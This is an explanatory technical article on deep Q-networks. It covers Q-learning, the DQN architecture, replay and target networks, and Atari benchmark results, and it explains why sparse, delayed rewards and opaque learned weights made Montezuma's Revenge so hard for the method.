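# Why deep Q-networks learn opaque policies and fail when rewards are rare and late

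## Learning from reward, and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. Its only feedback on how well it is doing is a number called the reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that together turn an input, such as a screen image, into an output. The best-known early example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which the company DeepMind published between 2013 and 2015. It learned to play dozens of Atari video games from screen images.

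Critics soon complained that the network scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, that it needed weeks of play to learn a single game, and that nobody could tell from its weights why it acted as it did. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) still count low data efficiency and lack of interpretability among the main obstacles to practical use, and they test their remedy on Montezuma's Revenge. Like many before them, they hope that a plan made of named steps will help with both rare rewards and opacity. It is much less clear whether those two problems have a common cause.

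### Reward, return and value

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in some state and picks an action, and the environment, here a game, responds with a new state and a reward. Strictly, a state contains everything that affects what can happen next, so knowing the earlier history wouldn't help predict it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

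A good policy looks beyond the next reward to the return, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 100 that is 100 steps away counts as about 37 now. With γ = 0.999, it counts as about 90. Researchers judge game-playing agents by their undiscounted score, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally score better if they train on the discounted sum, which gives them a reason to score sooner.

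The quantity that gives the deep Q-network its name is the action value, or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. An agent that knew every Q-value exactly would need nothing else: in each state it would take the action with the highest one. Q-values also hang together in a way that makes them learnable, which the Bellman equation expresses:

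Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over any randomness. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Chris Watkins turned this equation into a learning procedure, Q-learning, in 1989. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action, all zeros at first. After each step it shifts one entry part of the way towards the right-hand side of the equation:

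new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how large a part.

Suppose a figure is on a ladder below a key worth 100 points, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the game ends when the figure gets the key. In one game it happens to jump from the top of the ladder and gets the key. The entry for "jump" at the top becomes 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 0 − 0) = 50. In the next game it climbs from the foot of the ladder to the top. The climb earns no points, but the best entry in the row for the top is now 50, so the entry for "up" at the foot becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0) = 22.5. After many repetitions the two entries settle at 100 and 90.

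The second of these updates used bootstrapping, which means it moved one estimate towards a target that contained another estimate. Bootstrapping lets an agent learn before a game ends. In this simple form, each visit to a path extends a reward's effect on the estimates back by one step. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the entries of the table converge to the true values in any finite problem if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent never stops trying every action in every state.

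### Exploration and credit assignment

That last condition is hard to meet, because an agent that always took the action it currently rated best would never find out about the others. The usual compromise is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent takes the best-rated action except on a small share ε of steps, when it acts at random. Many designers start ε at 1, which makes every action random, and lower it gradually. It is often 0.05 or 0.1 once training is well under way. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the rule is useful for exploring close to what the agent already does, but doesn't push it towards distant parts of the game.

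Exploration is trying actions to find out what they lead to. Credit assignment is working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. In the ladder example, the first lucky jump was exploration, and the 22.5 for the climb came from credit assignment. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction, between finding a sequence of actions that leads to a reward and learning from that sequence once it is found, though it also includes coping with slightly different situations in the second part.

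Sparse and delayed rewards cause different problems. A reward is sparse if it is zero in nearly every situation that an untrained agent reaches, which makes exploration hard. A reward is delayed if it arrives many steps after the actions that earned it, which makes credit assignment hard. A game can have either property without the other. Montezuma's Revenge has both, which is one reason people often conflate them.

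Designers can also add an intrinsic reward to the game's score, given for reaching something new or finishing a subtask. Kulkarni and colleagues' agent, for instance, receives one when the character on the screen reaches an object that the agent has set as its current goal, such as a ladder or a door.

### The Atari test suite

Most of the evidence on deep Q-networks comes from one collection of Atari 2600 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) gave learning programs a common interface to a software copy of the console, which dates from 1977. The games were attractive because commercial designers had made them for people, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit a favourite method. The agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high in 128 colours, and chooses among 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with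 or without the button. The reward is the change in the score.

Screens of this size rule out a table. Their 33,600 pixels could form so many pictures that the number has more than 70,000 digits. Nearly all of those pictures never occur in any game, but even the console's 128 bytes of memory allow about 10³⁰⁸ states. A table also treats two screens that differ in a single pixel as unrelated, so whatever the agent learned on one is of no use on the other. Machado and colleagues explain that the solution is to replace the table with a formula whose weights the agent adjusts, so that it can produce estimates for screens the agent has never met. In 2012 these formulas were simple sums over features that people had designed by hand, such as which colours appear in which part of the screen. The deep Q-network used a neural network instead of these sums.

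Those early agents already had trouble with Montezuma's Revenge. The best of the five feature sets that Bellemare and colleagues tried averaged 10.7 points a game, or roughly one key every nine games. The other four averaged less than half a point, about the same as random play. Two search programs that could use the emulator to look ahead scored zero. In their 2012 paper, Bellemare and colleagues attributed this to a need for high-level planning.

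Research in this area measures time in both frames and steps. A frame is one screen image, and the console draws 60 a second. A step is one decision by the agent. The chosen action is usually repeated for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. The usual training run of 200 million frames is therefore 50 million steps, or about 38 days of play at normal speed.

The original suite was a flawed test of learning. Atari games are almost perfectly repeatable, so the same button presses from the same start give the same result. An agent can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues showed this with a program called the Brute, which replays the best sequence it has found so far with an occasional random change. It averaged 1,432 points at Space Invaders, while a deep Q-network averaged 673.

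They then introduced sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of using the new one. The Brute's score fell to 148 points, while the deep Q-network's, at 687, hardly changed. The disturbance is mild because, if the agent holds each decision for four frames, the new action fails to take effect at all only about once in 256 times. More often, it starts a frame or two late. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the current documentation of the suite, explains that 25% was chosen because it was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag. Sticky actions are now on by default, but many older results predate them, and scores from a fully repeatable game may partly reflect memorization.

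### The first room

Parker Brothers published Montezuma's Revenge in 1984. The player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through an underground pyramid full of keys, doors, jewels and deadly creatures. On the Atari 2600, the game has three levels of 24 rooms each, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). Most of the argument about deep Q-networks concerns the first room, where the explorer starts on a platform at the top.

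1. Climb down the middle ladder.
2. Get onto the rope, and by way of the rope to the right-hand side of the room.
3. Climb down the right ladder to the floor.
4. Walk left along the floor and jump over a rolling skull.
5. Climb up the left ladder.
6. Jump to the key. This brings 100 points, the first reward in the game.
7. Go back with the key: down the left ladder, past the skull again, and up by the right ladder, the rope and the middle ladder.
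8. Walk into one of the two doors, in the top left and top right corners. The door opens and brings 300 points.

Nothing else in the room gives points, so an agent can score at most 400 there. Opening the door uses up the key, as *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) notes, and each further door needs another key.

Mistakes are easy to make. Parker Brothers' *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984), the manual for the versions on other machines, warns that the player loses a life by touching a skull or falling too far, and that the player's character, Panama Joe, cannot jump onto or off a ladder. Some of the manual's figures, such as 50 points for a key, don't apply to the Atari 2600 version, but the hazards do. *JAXtari* (2026), a rebuild of the Atari suite, for example, has a switch to turn off fall damage.

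When the explorer loses a life, the score does not drop, so the agent receives a reward of zero, the same as for a safe step along the floor. Dying lowers the agent's total reward only by preventing it from collecting later rewards. Some researchers increase that loss by ending the training episode when a life is lost; Kulkarni and colleagues end theirs when the explorer hits the skull. Machado and colleagues advise against this, partly because it gives the agent information specific to the game, and recommend ending an episode only when the game is over.

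*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that a player has to visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms and collect at least three of the four keys to finish the first level. The player must also save two of those keys until the third-to-last room. An agent that uses every key on the nearest door, for a quick 300 points, may be unable to finish.

### Opaque and readable policies

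Anyone can read the table from the ladder example and see that the entry for "up" at the foot of the ladder is 22.5 because the next row holds a 50, which is there because of the key. In a network, each weight affects the values of a great many screens, and there is no entry to look up for the ladder or the key. A policy is opaque when a person cannot read its reasons for acting from its parameters. An opaque policy need not be secret or unpredictable. Anyone with the weights can compute exactly which action the network will rate highest on any given screen, but this does not reveal the reason for the rating.

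Making such an agent interpretable can mean two different things. One is post-hoc explanation, in which someone produces an account of a trained network without changing how the network works. The standard example is a saliency map, a picture marking the pixels that most affect the output. Because the network does not depend on the account, the account can be persuasive but wrong. The other is interpretability by construction, in which the parts that make the decisions are themselves readable, such as a set of rules or a plan like "right ladder, key, door". The explanation then always matches the decision because it produces the decision. However, somebody has to supply the vocabulary, and some component, which may well be another opaque network, has to determine from the pixels whether a statement like "has key" is true.

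A single agent can combine readable and opaque parts. Yao and colleagues describe the first room with five true-or-false statements, four about where the explorer is and one about the key, and a planning program orders steps defined in those terms. The order of the steps is therefore readable by design. Once the agent has discovered a step, a large language model gives it a name, such as "act(RightLadder, MiddleLadder)". The name is a post-hoc description, although the system also uses it to find earlier skills to reuse. A Q-network controls the joystick within each step, so how the explorer gets over the skull remains as obscure as before.

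## 2013 to 2015, a network that learns action values from pixels

By 2013, researchers had long tried to replace the table of Q-values with a neural network, mostly without success. The one famous success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in 1992. It learned by playing against itself, using a small network to estimate how good each position was. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, recalls that the program only matched an earlier one trained on human experts' moves when its input was just the board position. It rivaled the best human players after Tesauro added carefully chosen features to the input and ran a million games of self-play.

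The same method did less well at chess, Go and checkers. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), many researchers concluded that it worked only for backgammon, perhaps because the dice produce varied positions without deliberate exploration by the player.

Q-learning with a network could also diverge, which means that the weights grow without limit. Suppose a formula with a single weight w values one screen at w and the next at 2w. Neither screen brings any reward, and the game then ends, so both true values are 0. If w starts slightly above 0, an update for the earlier screen moves its estimate towards 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which raises w and therefore the target too. At a learning rate of 0.1, each such update increases w by 9.8%, and after 100 of them w is more than 11,000 times as large. Updates for the later screen, whose target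 is 0, would reduce w, so w grows without limit only if the agent trains on the earlier screen much more often. A table does not have this problem, because changing one entry does not change the others.

Most researchers fell back on linear formulas, which are weighted sums of hand-made features. These had better guarantees, but their performance depended heavily on the features. The strongest earlier Atari programs removed the background and treated each of the 128 colours as a separate input layer. Many Atari games draw each kind of object in its own colour, so in those games a layer is nearly a ready-made map of where the skulls or the ladders are.

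Neural fitted Q-iteration, one method that trained networks stably, restarted training from scratch hundreds of times. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues judged it too inefficient for large networks. They wanted a single network that chose joystick actions from pixels and kept learning as it played. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this end-to-end learning because the network goes from picture to action without hand-made features.

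### From the screen to one number per action

The 2015 version of the deep Q-network starts with fixed image processing. The console can display only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames. To stop them flickering, the program takes the higher of each pixel's values in two successive frames. It then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels.

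A single picture does not show which way a ball or a skull is moving, so the input is the last four pictures, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt the system, point out in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that these are the last four pictures on which the agent made a decision, not four successive frames. The agent decides once every four frames, so the pictures span about a fifth of a second. Earlier events affect its choice only if they have left a trace on the screen.

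The first three layers are convolutions. A convolution slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the numbers underneath at each position. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it responds the same way to a pattern anywhere on the screen. After every layer except the last, the network replaces negative results with zero. Without that step, the layers together could compute only one large weighted sum.

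| Layer | What it computes | Size of the result | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 positions at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 position at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units, each a weighted sum of all 3,136 numbers below | 512 | 1,606,144 |
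| Output | one weighted sum of the 512 units for each action | 18 | 9,234 |

The 2015 network had 1,693,362 weights for a game that uses all 18 actions, counting one constant for each filter and unit. The 2013 network was less than half as large, with two convolutional layers and 256 units in the fully connected layer.

Some earlier Q-networks took the action as part of the input, so the program had to run them once for each action. The deep Q-network instead has a separate output for each action, so a single run gives all 18 Q-values.

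### Learning from stored experience

At the start the weights are random, and so the Q-values are meaningless. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, list the settings of the training procedure, which repeats these steps:

1. The agent chooses an action by the epsilon-greedy rule.
2. It records the screens before and after, the action and the reward.
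3. The record goes into a memory of the latest million steps and replaces the oldest record there.
4. After every fourth step, the program draws 32 records at random from the memory and adjusts the weights once.
5. After every 10,000 steps, it copies the weights into a second network, the target network, which stays fixed until the next copy.

The adjustment in item 4 reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's estimates are from their targets:

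L(θ) = average of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

Here θ stands for all the weights of the network in training and θ⁻ for the older weights in the target network. The rest is the Bellman equation from the table version, with γ = 0.99. Suppose the network gives "up" a value of 0.50 on some screen, that action brings no reward, and the target network's best value for the next screen is 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, the error is 0.292, and its square is about 0.085. If the game ends at that step, the target is just the reward. The other 17 outputs for the screen don't enter the loss, because the agent has no record of where those actions would have led.

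The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Here the correct answers come from a network that is still learning, whereas in ordinary uses, such as labelling photographs, they stay fixed.

Drawing old records at random is called experience replay, and it deals with the lopsided training that made w diverge. Successive screens are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would repeat almost the same update many times. The agent's own choices make this worse. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent that currently rates "left" best collects mostly screens from the left-hand side, and if it switches to rating "right" best, its training data switch sides too. The memory holds about 18 hours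 of play, so random draws average over many such phases. Replay also gets more use out of each step, because the program draws 32 records for every four steps and so uses each record about eight times before discarding it.

All records have the same chance of being drawn, so the step on which an agent picks up its first key would also be drawn about eight times, as often as a step along the floor. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the memory does not single out important steps and suggested favouring those from which the network could learn most.

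The target network addresses the feedback from estimates to targets. Successive screens look alike, so an update that raises the value of an action on one screen tends to raise all the values on the next, which raises the target too. A target computed from a frozen copy of the network stays fixed until the next copy is made. In the one-weight example, w would rise to at most 1.98 times its old value between copies, which slows its growth but doesn't prevent it. The method has no proof of convergence, although Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their 2013 runs, which used replay but no separate target network.

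Training clips both rewards and errors to keep them in a manageable range. Scores differ enormously between games, so the designers counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 in order to use one learning rate for all games. The network therefore learns nothing about how large a reward is. In Montezuma's Revenge, the key (100 points) and the door (300 points) would count the same. Error clipping limits how much any one prediction error can change the weights, so an error of 10 has no more effect than an error of 1.

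The share of random actions, ε, falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps, which are 2% of the training, and then stays at 0.1. Early on, the Q-values are no use for choosing actions, so acting at random loses nothing and fills the memory with varied screens. Roderick and colleagues found that the original program also plays 50,000 random steps before first adjusting the network, to keep it from overfitting to its earliest experience.

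Roderick and colleagues also drew attention to a setting, mentioned only briefly in the 2015 article, that ends each training episode when the agent loses a life. The target for a fatal step therefore contains no future reward. Without this setting, the agent learned Breakout more slowly and less steadily, and did much worse at Seaquest throughout training.

### Scores on seven games and then on 49

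In the 2013 paper, the network trained on seven games for 10 million frames each. It beat earlier learning methods on all seven, often by a wide margin. At Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it averaged 168 points, against 6 for the best of those methods and 31 for an expert human player. It also beat the human at Pong and Enduro. It scored far below the human at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues thought was because these games require strategies that extend over long time scales.

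For the 2015 experiment, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch on each of 49 games, using the same design and settings for all of them. They had chosen the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), in which even random play scores some points. Each network trained for 50 million steps, which the article calls "frames", or about 38 days of play. This training took van Hasselt and colleagues about a week per game on one graphics processor.

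The comparison was with a professional games tester, who had about two hours to practise each game and then played about 20 times, for up to five minutes at a time and without sound. The trained network played each game 30 times under the same time limit, with ε at 0.05. Mnih and colleagues put the results on a scale on which random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

100 × (network's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

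The network beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It scored above 75% on 29, the level they set for "human-level" play, and on 23 of those 29 it at least matched the tester. The median over all 49 games was 93.5%. The mean was much higher, 241.1%, because the network outscored the tester many times over in a few games, such as Boxing and Breakout. Van Hasselt and colleagues reprint the scores for every game, including these:

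| Game | Random play | Human tester | Deep Q-network | On the 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Asteroids | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

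Two of the three games that had seemed to need long-range strategy in 2013 were now close to or above the tester's level. Part of this improvement comes from lower human scores, since the expert in the 2013 comparison had reached 3,690 at Space Invaders. But with a larger network and longer training, the network's own score also more than tripled at Space Invaders and rose fivefold at Q*bert. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the method cannot learn to play a game well.

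Not all the low scores come from rare rewards. Random play scores 719 points at Asteroids, so the agent had plenty of reward to learn from, but it still reached only 7%.

Montezuma's Revenge is at the bottom of the list. The tester averaged 4,366.7 points, far more than the 400 available in the first room. The network averaged zero, and since the game never deducts points, it cannot have picked up the first key in any of its 30 games. An agent using the best of the hand-made features that Bellemare and colleagues tried in 2012 did pick up the key occasionally.

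Mnih and colleagues mentioned Montezuma's Revenge in one sentence, as an example of a game that demands "temporally extended planning strategies", a major challenge for all agents of the time. They contrasted it with Breakout, where the network learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and destroyed many bricks. Digging the tunnel takes some foresight, but the agent gets a reward for every brick along the way, while an agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge gets nothing until it reaches the key. A score of zero could therefore mean either that the network was bad at planning or that it had never received a reward to plan for.

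### How much replay and the target network contributed

To find out which parts mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained versions of the network with replay, the target network or both switched off. These runs lasted 10 million frames, a fifth of the full training. Parr gives the scores for the five games in the test:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
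| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without replay or the target network, the system barely beat random play at Breakout and River Raid, where random actions earn 1.7 and about 1,339 points. Replay made the larger difference on four of the five games, and *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) likewise describes it as the most important of the new features. On the fifth, Seaquest, the target network alone did better than replay alone, and the two together did far better than either. The figures probably understate how unstable the reduced versions were, because each is the highest average from repeated tests during training, so a network that peaked and then collapsed would keep its peak score.

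Even the complete system is unstable during training. Roderick and colleagues rebuilt it and came close to the original scores on the three games they tried, but they describe an agent that averages over 400 points at Breakout and, after more training, only about 200. To deal with this, the original designers kept the weights that scored best in testing.

These collapses happen partly because the loss measures errors in the Q-values, while the score depends only on which action has the highest Q-value. Roderick and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose true values are 2 and 3. A network that estimates 0 and 1 is wrong about both but picks the right action. Further training might change the estimates to 2 and 1. The sum of the squared errors would fall from 8 to 4, but the agent would now pick the worse action. Q-values are often nearly equal, because on most screens a single action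 makes little difference to the rewards that follow soon after. In Breakout, the paddle can usually still reach the ball after one wrong move, so the Q-values for aiming the ball towards the future tunnel and away from it are almost the same.

The Q-values are also too high on average, because the target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, and the highest is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. If 18 actions are all worth exactly 0 and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate will average 17/19, or about 0.89. Bootstrapping then passes this overestimate back to earlier screens.

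Van Hasselt and colleagues found overestimates in all 49 games. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from the target network. One network's error therefore no longer both selects an action and inflates its value. The median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, but the score on Montezuma's Revenge remained zero.

### Why the network's knowledge is implicit

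By their own account, Mnih and colleagues built in the knowledge that the input consists of images, along with the game's score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left. They also made general choices, such as the discount factor, the four-frame hold and the settings they had tuned on five games. They did not supply the meanings of the actions, so none of the 18 outputs was labelled "up". Nor did they supply a list of objects, a map or the rules of the game.

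Everything else had to come from training. To play the first room well, the network's outputs would have to reflect which patch of pixels moves with the joystick, that ladders support the explorer and skulls kill him, and that a door is worth reaching only with a key. A person already knows much of this from other games and from life. Parr lists learning every new game from scratch, with no high-level knowledge, among the method's unsatisfying aspects.

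Everything the network learns is stored in those 1,693,362 weights (van Hasselt and colleagues give about 1.5 million). About 95% of them connect the last convolution to the 512 units above it. Each of these units combines 3,136 numbers from all over the screen, and each Q-value combines all 512 units. A weight is identified only by its position, which is arbitrary. Swapping two of the 512 units, along with their connections, leaves every Q-value unchanged, so the number of ways to arrange the layer without changing the network's behaviour has more than 1,100 digits.

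The loss does not impose an order on the network's hidden units, because it only compares the Q-value of the action taken with a target. Two networks could give identical Q-values on every screen but represent the key differently. In one, a single unit is active exactly when the explorer holds the key. In the other, the same information is spread over hundreds of units and mixed with the position of the skull. Their losses are equal, so training does not favor the readable one. A separate representation of "key", "door" or "a key opens a door" is at most one way to produce the right Q-values.

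The network may still contain such representations. Training could produce a unit that tracks the key if that were an efficient way to lower the loss. Mnih and colleagues thought that reward would push the convolutions towards features that matter for the score, and their map of the last hidden layer for Space Invaders gives this some support. But nobody can tell from the training procedure whether a given network contains such a unit or where it would be, so finding out requires examining the trained network separately.

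The network's outputs are easier to interpret than its weights. Mnih and colleagues tracked the network's highest Q-value during one game of Breakout. It rose from about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks to about 21 just before the ball broke through the wall, and to more than 23 afterwards. Each brick counted as 1, so a viewer can recognise these values as a forecast of many bricks to come. But the viewer cannot tell from the forecast which features of the screen raised it, or whether anything in the network corresponds to a tunnel through the wall.

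The deep Q-network became opaque because its designers let training choose its features, which also freed them from designing features for each game. Numerical targets alone do not make a policy opaque. The table in the ladder example learned from the same kind of targets and is readable, and the linear formulas of 2012 are partly readable because people defined their features in advance.

A deep Q-network's opacity has little to do with how well it plays. The network that scored 401 at Breakout and the one that scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge have the same hidden-layer design and loss function, and neither has labelled weights. Frequent rewards made the Breakout network good at its game but no easier to interpret.

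## Why rare and late rewards leave the network with nothing to learn

A deep Q-network can fail at a game like Montezuma's Revenge in four ways. The agent may never reach a reward. If it does, training may be slow to carry the reward's value back to the actions that led to it. Discounting may shrink a distant reward until ordinary errors in the Q-values hide it. And clipping may make a large reward count no more than a small one. Only an agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from. The other problems slow down or distort learning from a reward the agent has already received, so fixing one problem may not fix the others.

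### When the agent never finds the reward

Reaching the first key takes five manoeuvres in a row (two ladders, the rope, the skull and the climb to the key). The player often loses a life after one mistake, so the chances of completing each one multiply. If random play managed each manoeuvre once in 20 tries, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it would manage all five in a row once in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, tries. If a try lasted 100 steps on average, the standard training run of 50 million steps would allow 500,000 tries, and the chance that at least one of them reached the key would be about 14%.

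These odds are assumed, and the result is very sensitive to them. At 1 in 10 per manoeuvre, the same training run would reach the key about five times. With six manoeuvres at 1 in 20 each, the chance of reaching it even once would fall below 1%. The network can therefore learn one game and never succeed at another that is only slightly harder.

The search also narrows during training. After the first million steps, only one step in ten is random, and a random step picks among 18 actions, so any particular action the network does not favour comes up about once in 180 steps. Two such actions in a row come up once in 32,400 tries, and three once in 5.8 million. This would not matter if the network's favoured actions already covered most of the route, but there is no reason to expect that in the first room, before any reward.

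Without a reward, every record in the memory has r = 0. The target for each action is then 0.99 times the target network's highest value for the next screen, or 0 if the game ends there. If every Q-value is zero, all of them match their targets. A new network's outputs are small random numbers, but training pulls them towards zero. If the network fitted its targets perfectly, the largest output would shrink by at least 1% with each new copy of the target network. After 500 copies, a tenth of the training run, less than 1% of it would remain. The errors would then be tiny, and so would the changes to the weights.

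Such a network fits its data correctly, because no action in its memory has led to a reward. A step towards the rope and a step off the platform both have a target of zero, so small remaining errors determine which action gets the highest rating on a given screen. The network does not even learn to avoid the skull, because the target for a fatal step is also zero. More layers or more updates would only bring its estimates closer to zero.

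### When a reward turns up once

If the agent stumbles on the key, the program draws the record of that step about eight times before discarding it. Those draws can teach the network something about the final jump but much less about the start of the route, because each update uses only the reward for one step and an estimate of the next screen's value. The step before the jump cannot gain value until the jump's value has risen and the program has copied the new weights into the target network. The program makes a copy every 10,000 steps and has only about an 8% chance of drawing any given record between copies. If it stored values in a table instead of a network, with the same settings, the value would move back one step roughly every 13 copies. It would cover about eight steps, or half a second of play, in the 100 copies before the program discarded the records.

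A network usually does better than this, because raising the value of one screen also raises the values of neighbouring screens. The agent may also find the key again once it rates the last few steps more highly. But the same generalization can raise the values of similar-looking screens that don't lead to a reward.

In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Schaul, Quan and colleagues built a small game, Blind Cliffwalk, that shows how replaying records in a poor order slows learning. The game has n states in a row. In each state, one action is right and moves the agent on, while the other ends the game. Only the last right action brings a reward, so random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In their experiment, however, the agent didn't have to find the reward by chance, because they first filled the memory with the results of every possible sequence of actions. *Prioritized Sequence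 Experience Replay* (2019), which uses the same game, gives the size of this memory as 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps. For n = 16, that is 131,070 steps, only one of which has a reward.

A program that draws these records at random needs about 131,000 draws, on average, to hit the rewarded one. The right action one state earlier is in the memory twice, the one before that four times, and so on, so the reward first affects the estimate for the starting state after about 262,000 draws. Replaying the successful game backwards would take 16 updates. Schaul and colleagues compared random drawing with an unrealistic oracle that always picks the record whose update most reduces the overall error. The oracle's advantage grew exponentially with the number of states.

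Prioritized replay draws a record from memory more often if the record's last error was large. With this change, a deep Q-network did better on 41 of 49 Atari games. The method helps when the memory contains successes that the program rarely draws. It doesn't help when the memory contains no successes and all the errors are close to zero, because there is nothing to prioritize.

Keeping old records seems to matter more than usual in games with rare rewards. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) tested Rainbow, a successor to the deep Q-network that combines several improvements, on 14 Atari games with different memory settings. In one comparison, the memory held 10 million steps, and the oldest records were either 2.5 million or 250,000 updates old. Agents with the fresher records did better on most games but much worse on Montezuma's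 Revenge and Private Eye, even though they played ten times as much. Fedus and colleagues concluded that agents that learn only from their newest policies do not seem able to find the sparse reward.

Another possible explanation is that some of the rare successes left the memory almost unused. To keep its records fresh, the agent collected 40 steps for each update instead of 4. With batches of 32, it would use each record 0.8 times on average instead of 8, and uniform random sampling would never draw 45% of them. Rainbow's prioritized replay should reduce this effect but may not have prevented it.

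When Fedus and colleagues made the memory ten times larger, the original deep Q-network's score changed by only 0.1%, while Rainbow's rose by 28.7%. They traced the difference to Rainbow's n-step returns, which add up the actual rewards from several successive steps before using an estimate for the rest. With n = 3, each update carries a reward back three steps instead of one.

### How small the first trace of a late reward is

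A late reward also changes the values of early actions very little at first. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) consider a table of action values that all start at zero, in a game that gives a reward R only at the last step. They prove that the value of an action i steps before the end cannot change until at least i games have passed, and that its first change is only αⁱ⁺¹ × R, where α is the learning rate. With a reward of 100 and α = 0.1, the value of an action ten steps before the end first rises by a billionth of a point.

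From this they conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay. This applies to an agent whose path varies from game to game. If the agent repeats exactly the same path, later updates build on one another and the estimates improve much faster. The estimate for an action i steps before the end then reaches half its final value after about (i + 1)/α games. For a delay of 100 steps and α = 0.1, that is about 1,000 games. An agent can easily collect a thousand repetitions in Breakout, where it hits bricks in every game, but not if each success takes 3.2 million tries.

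### What discounting leaves of a distant reward

Even if training has carried a reward's value all the way back, discounting makes that value small. The deep Q-network uses a discount factor of 0.99 and makes 15 decisions a second:

| Delay in steps | Time in the game | Share left at γ = 0.99 | Share left at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 seconds | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 7 seconds | 0.37 | 0.90 |
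| 500 | 33 seconds | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 67 seconds | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Small values matter in a network because its estimates contain errors. In an exact table, the best action would still have the highest entry, however low all the entries were. The difference between two actions' values is also much smaller than the values themselves. If the key is worth 1 and is 100 steps away, the right action is worth 0.366 and an action that wastes one step is worth 0.362. If the key is 500 steps away, the difference is less than 0.0001.

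A discount factor closer to 1 preserves more of a late reward's value. But according to *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), giving future rewards too much weight makes some tasks slow and unstable to learn. The paper's agent therefore chooses its time horizon separately for each game as it trains. Changing the discount factor doesn't help an agent that has not yet found a reward, because it has no reward to discount.

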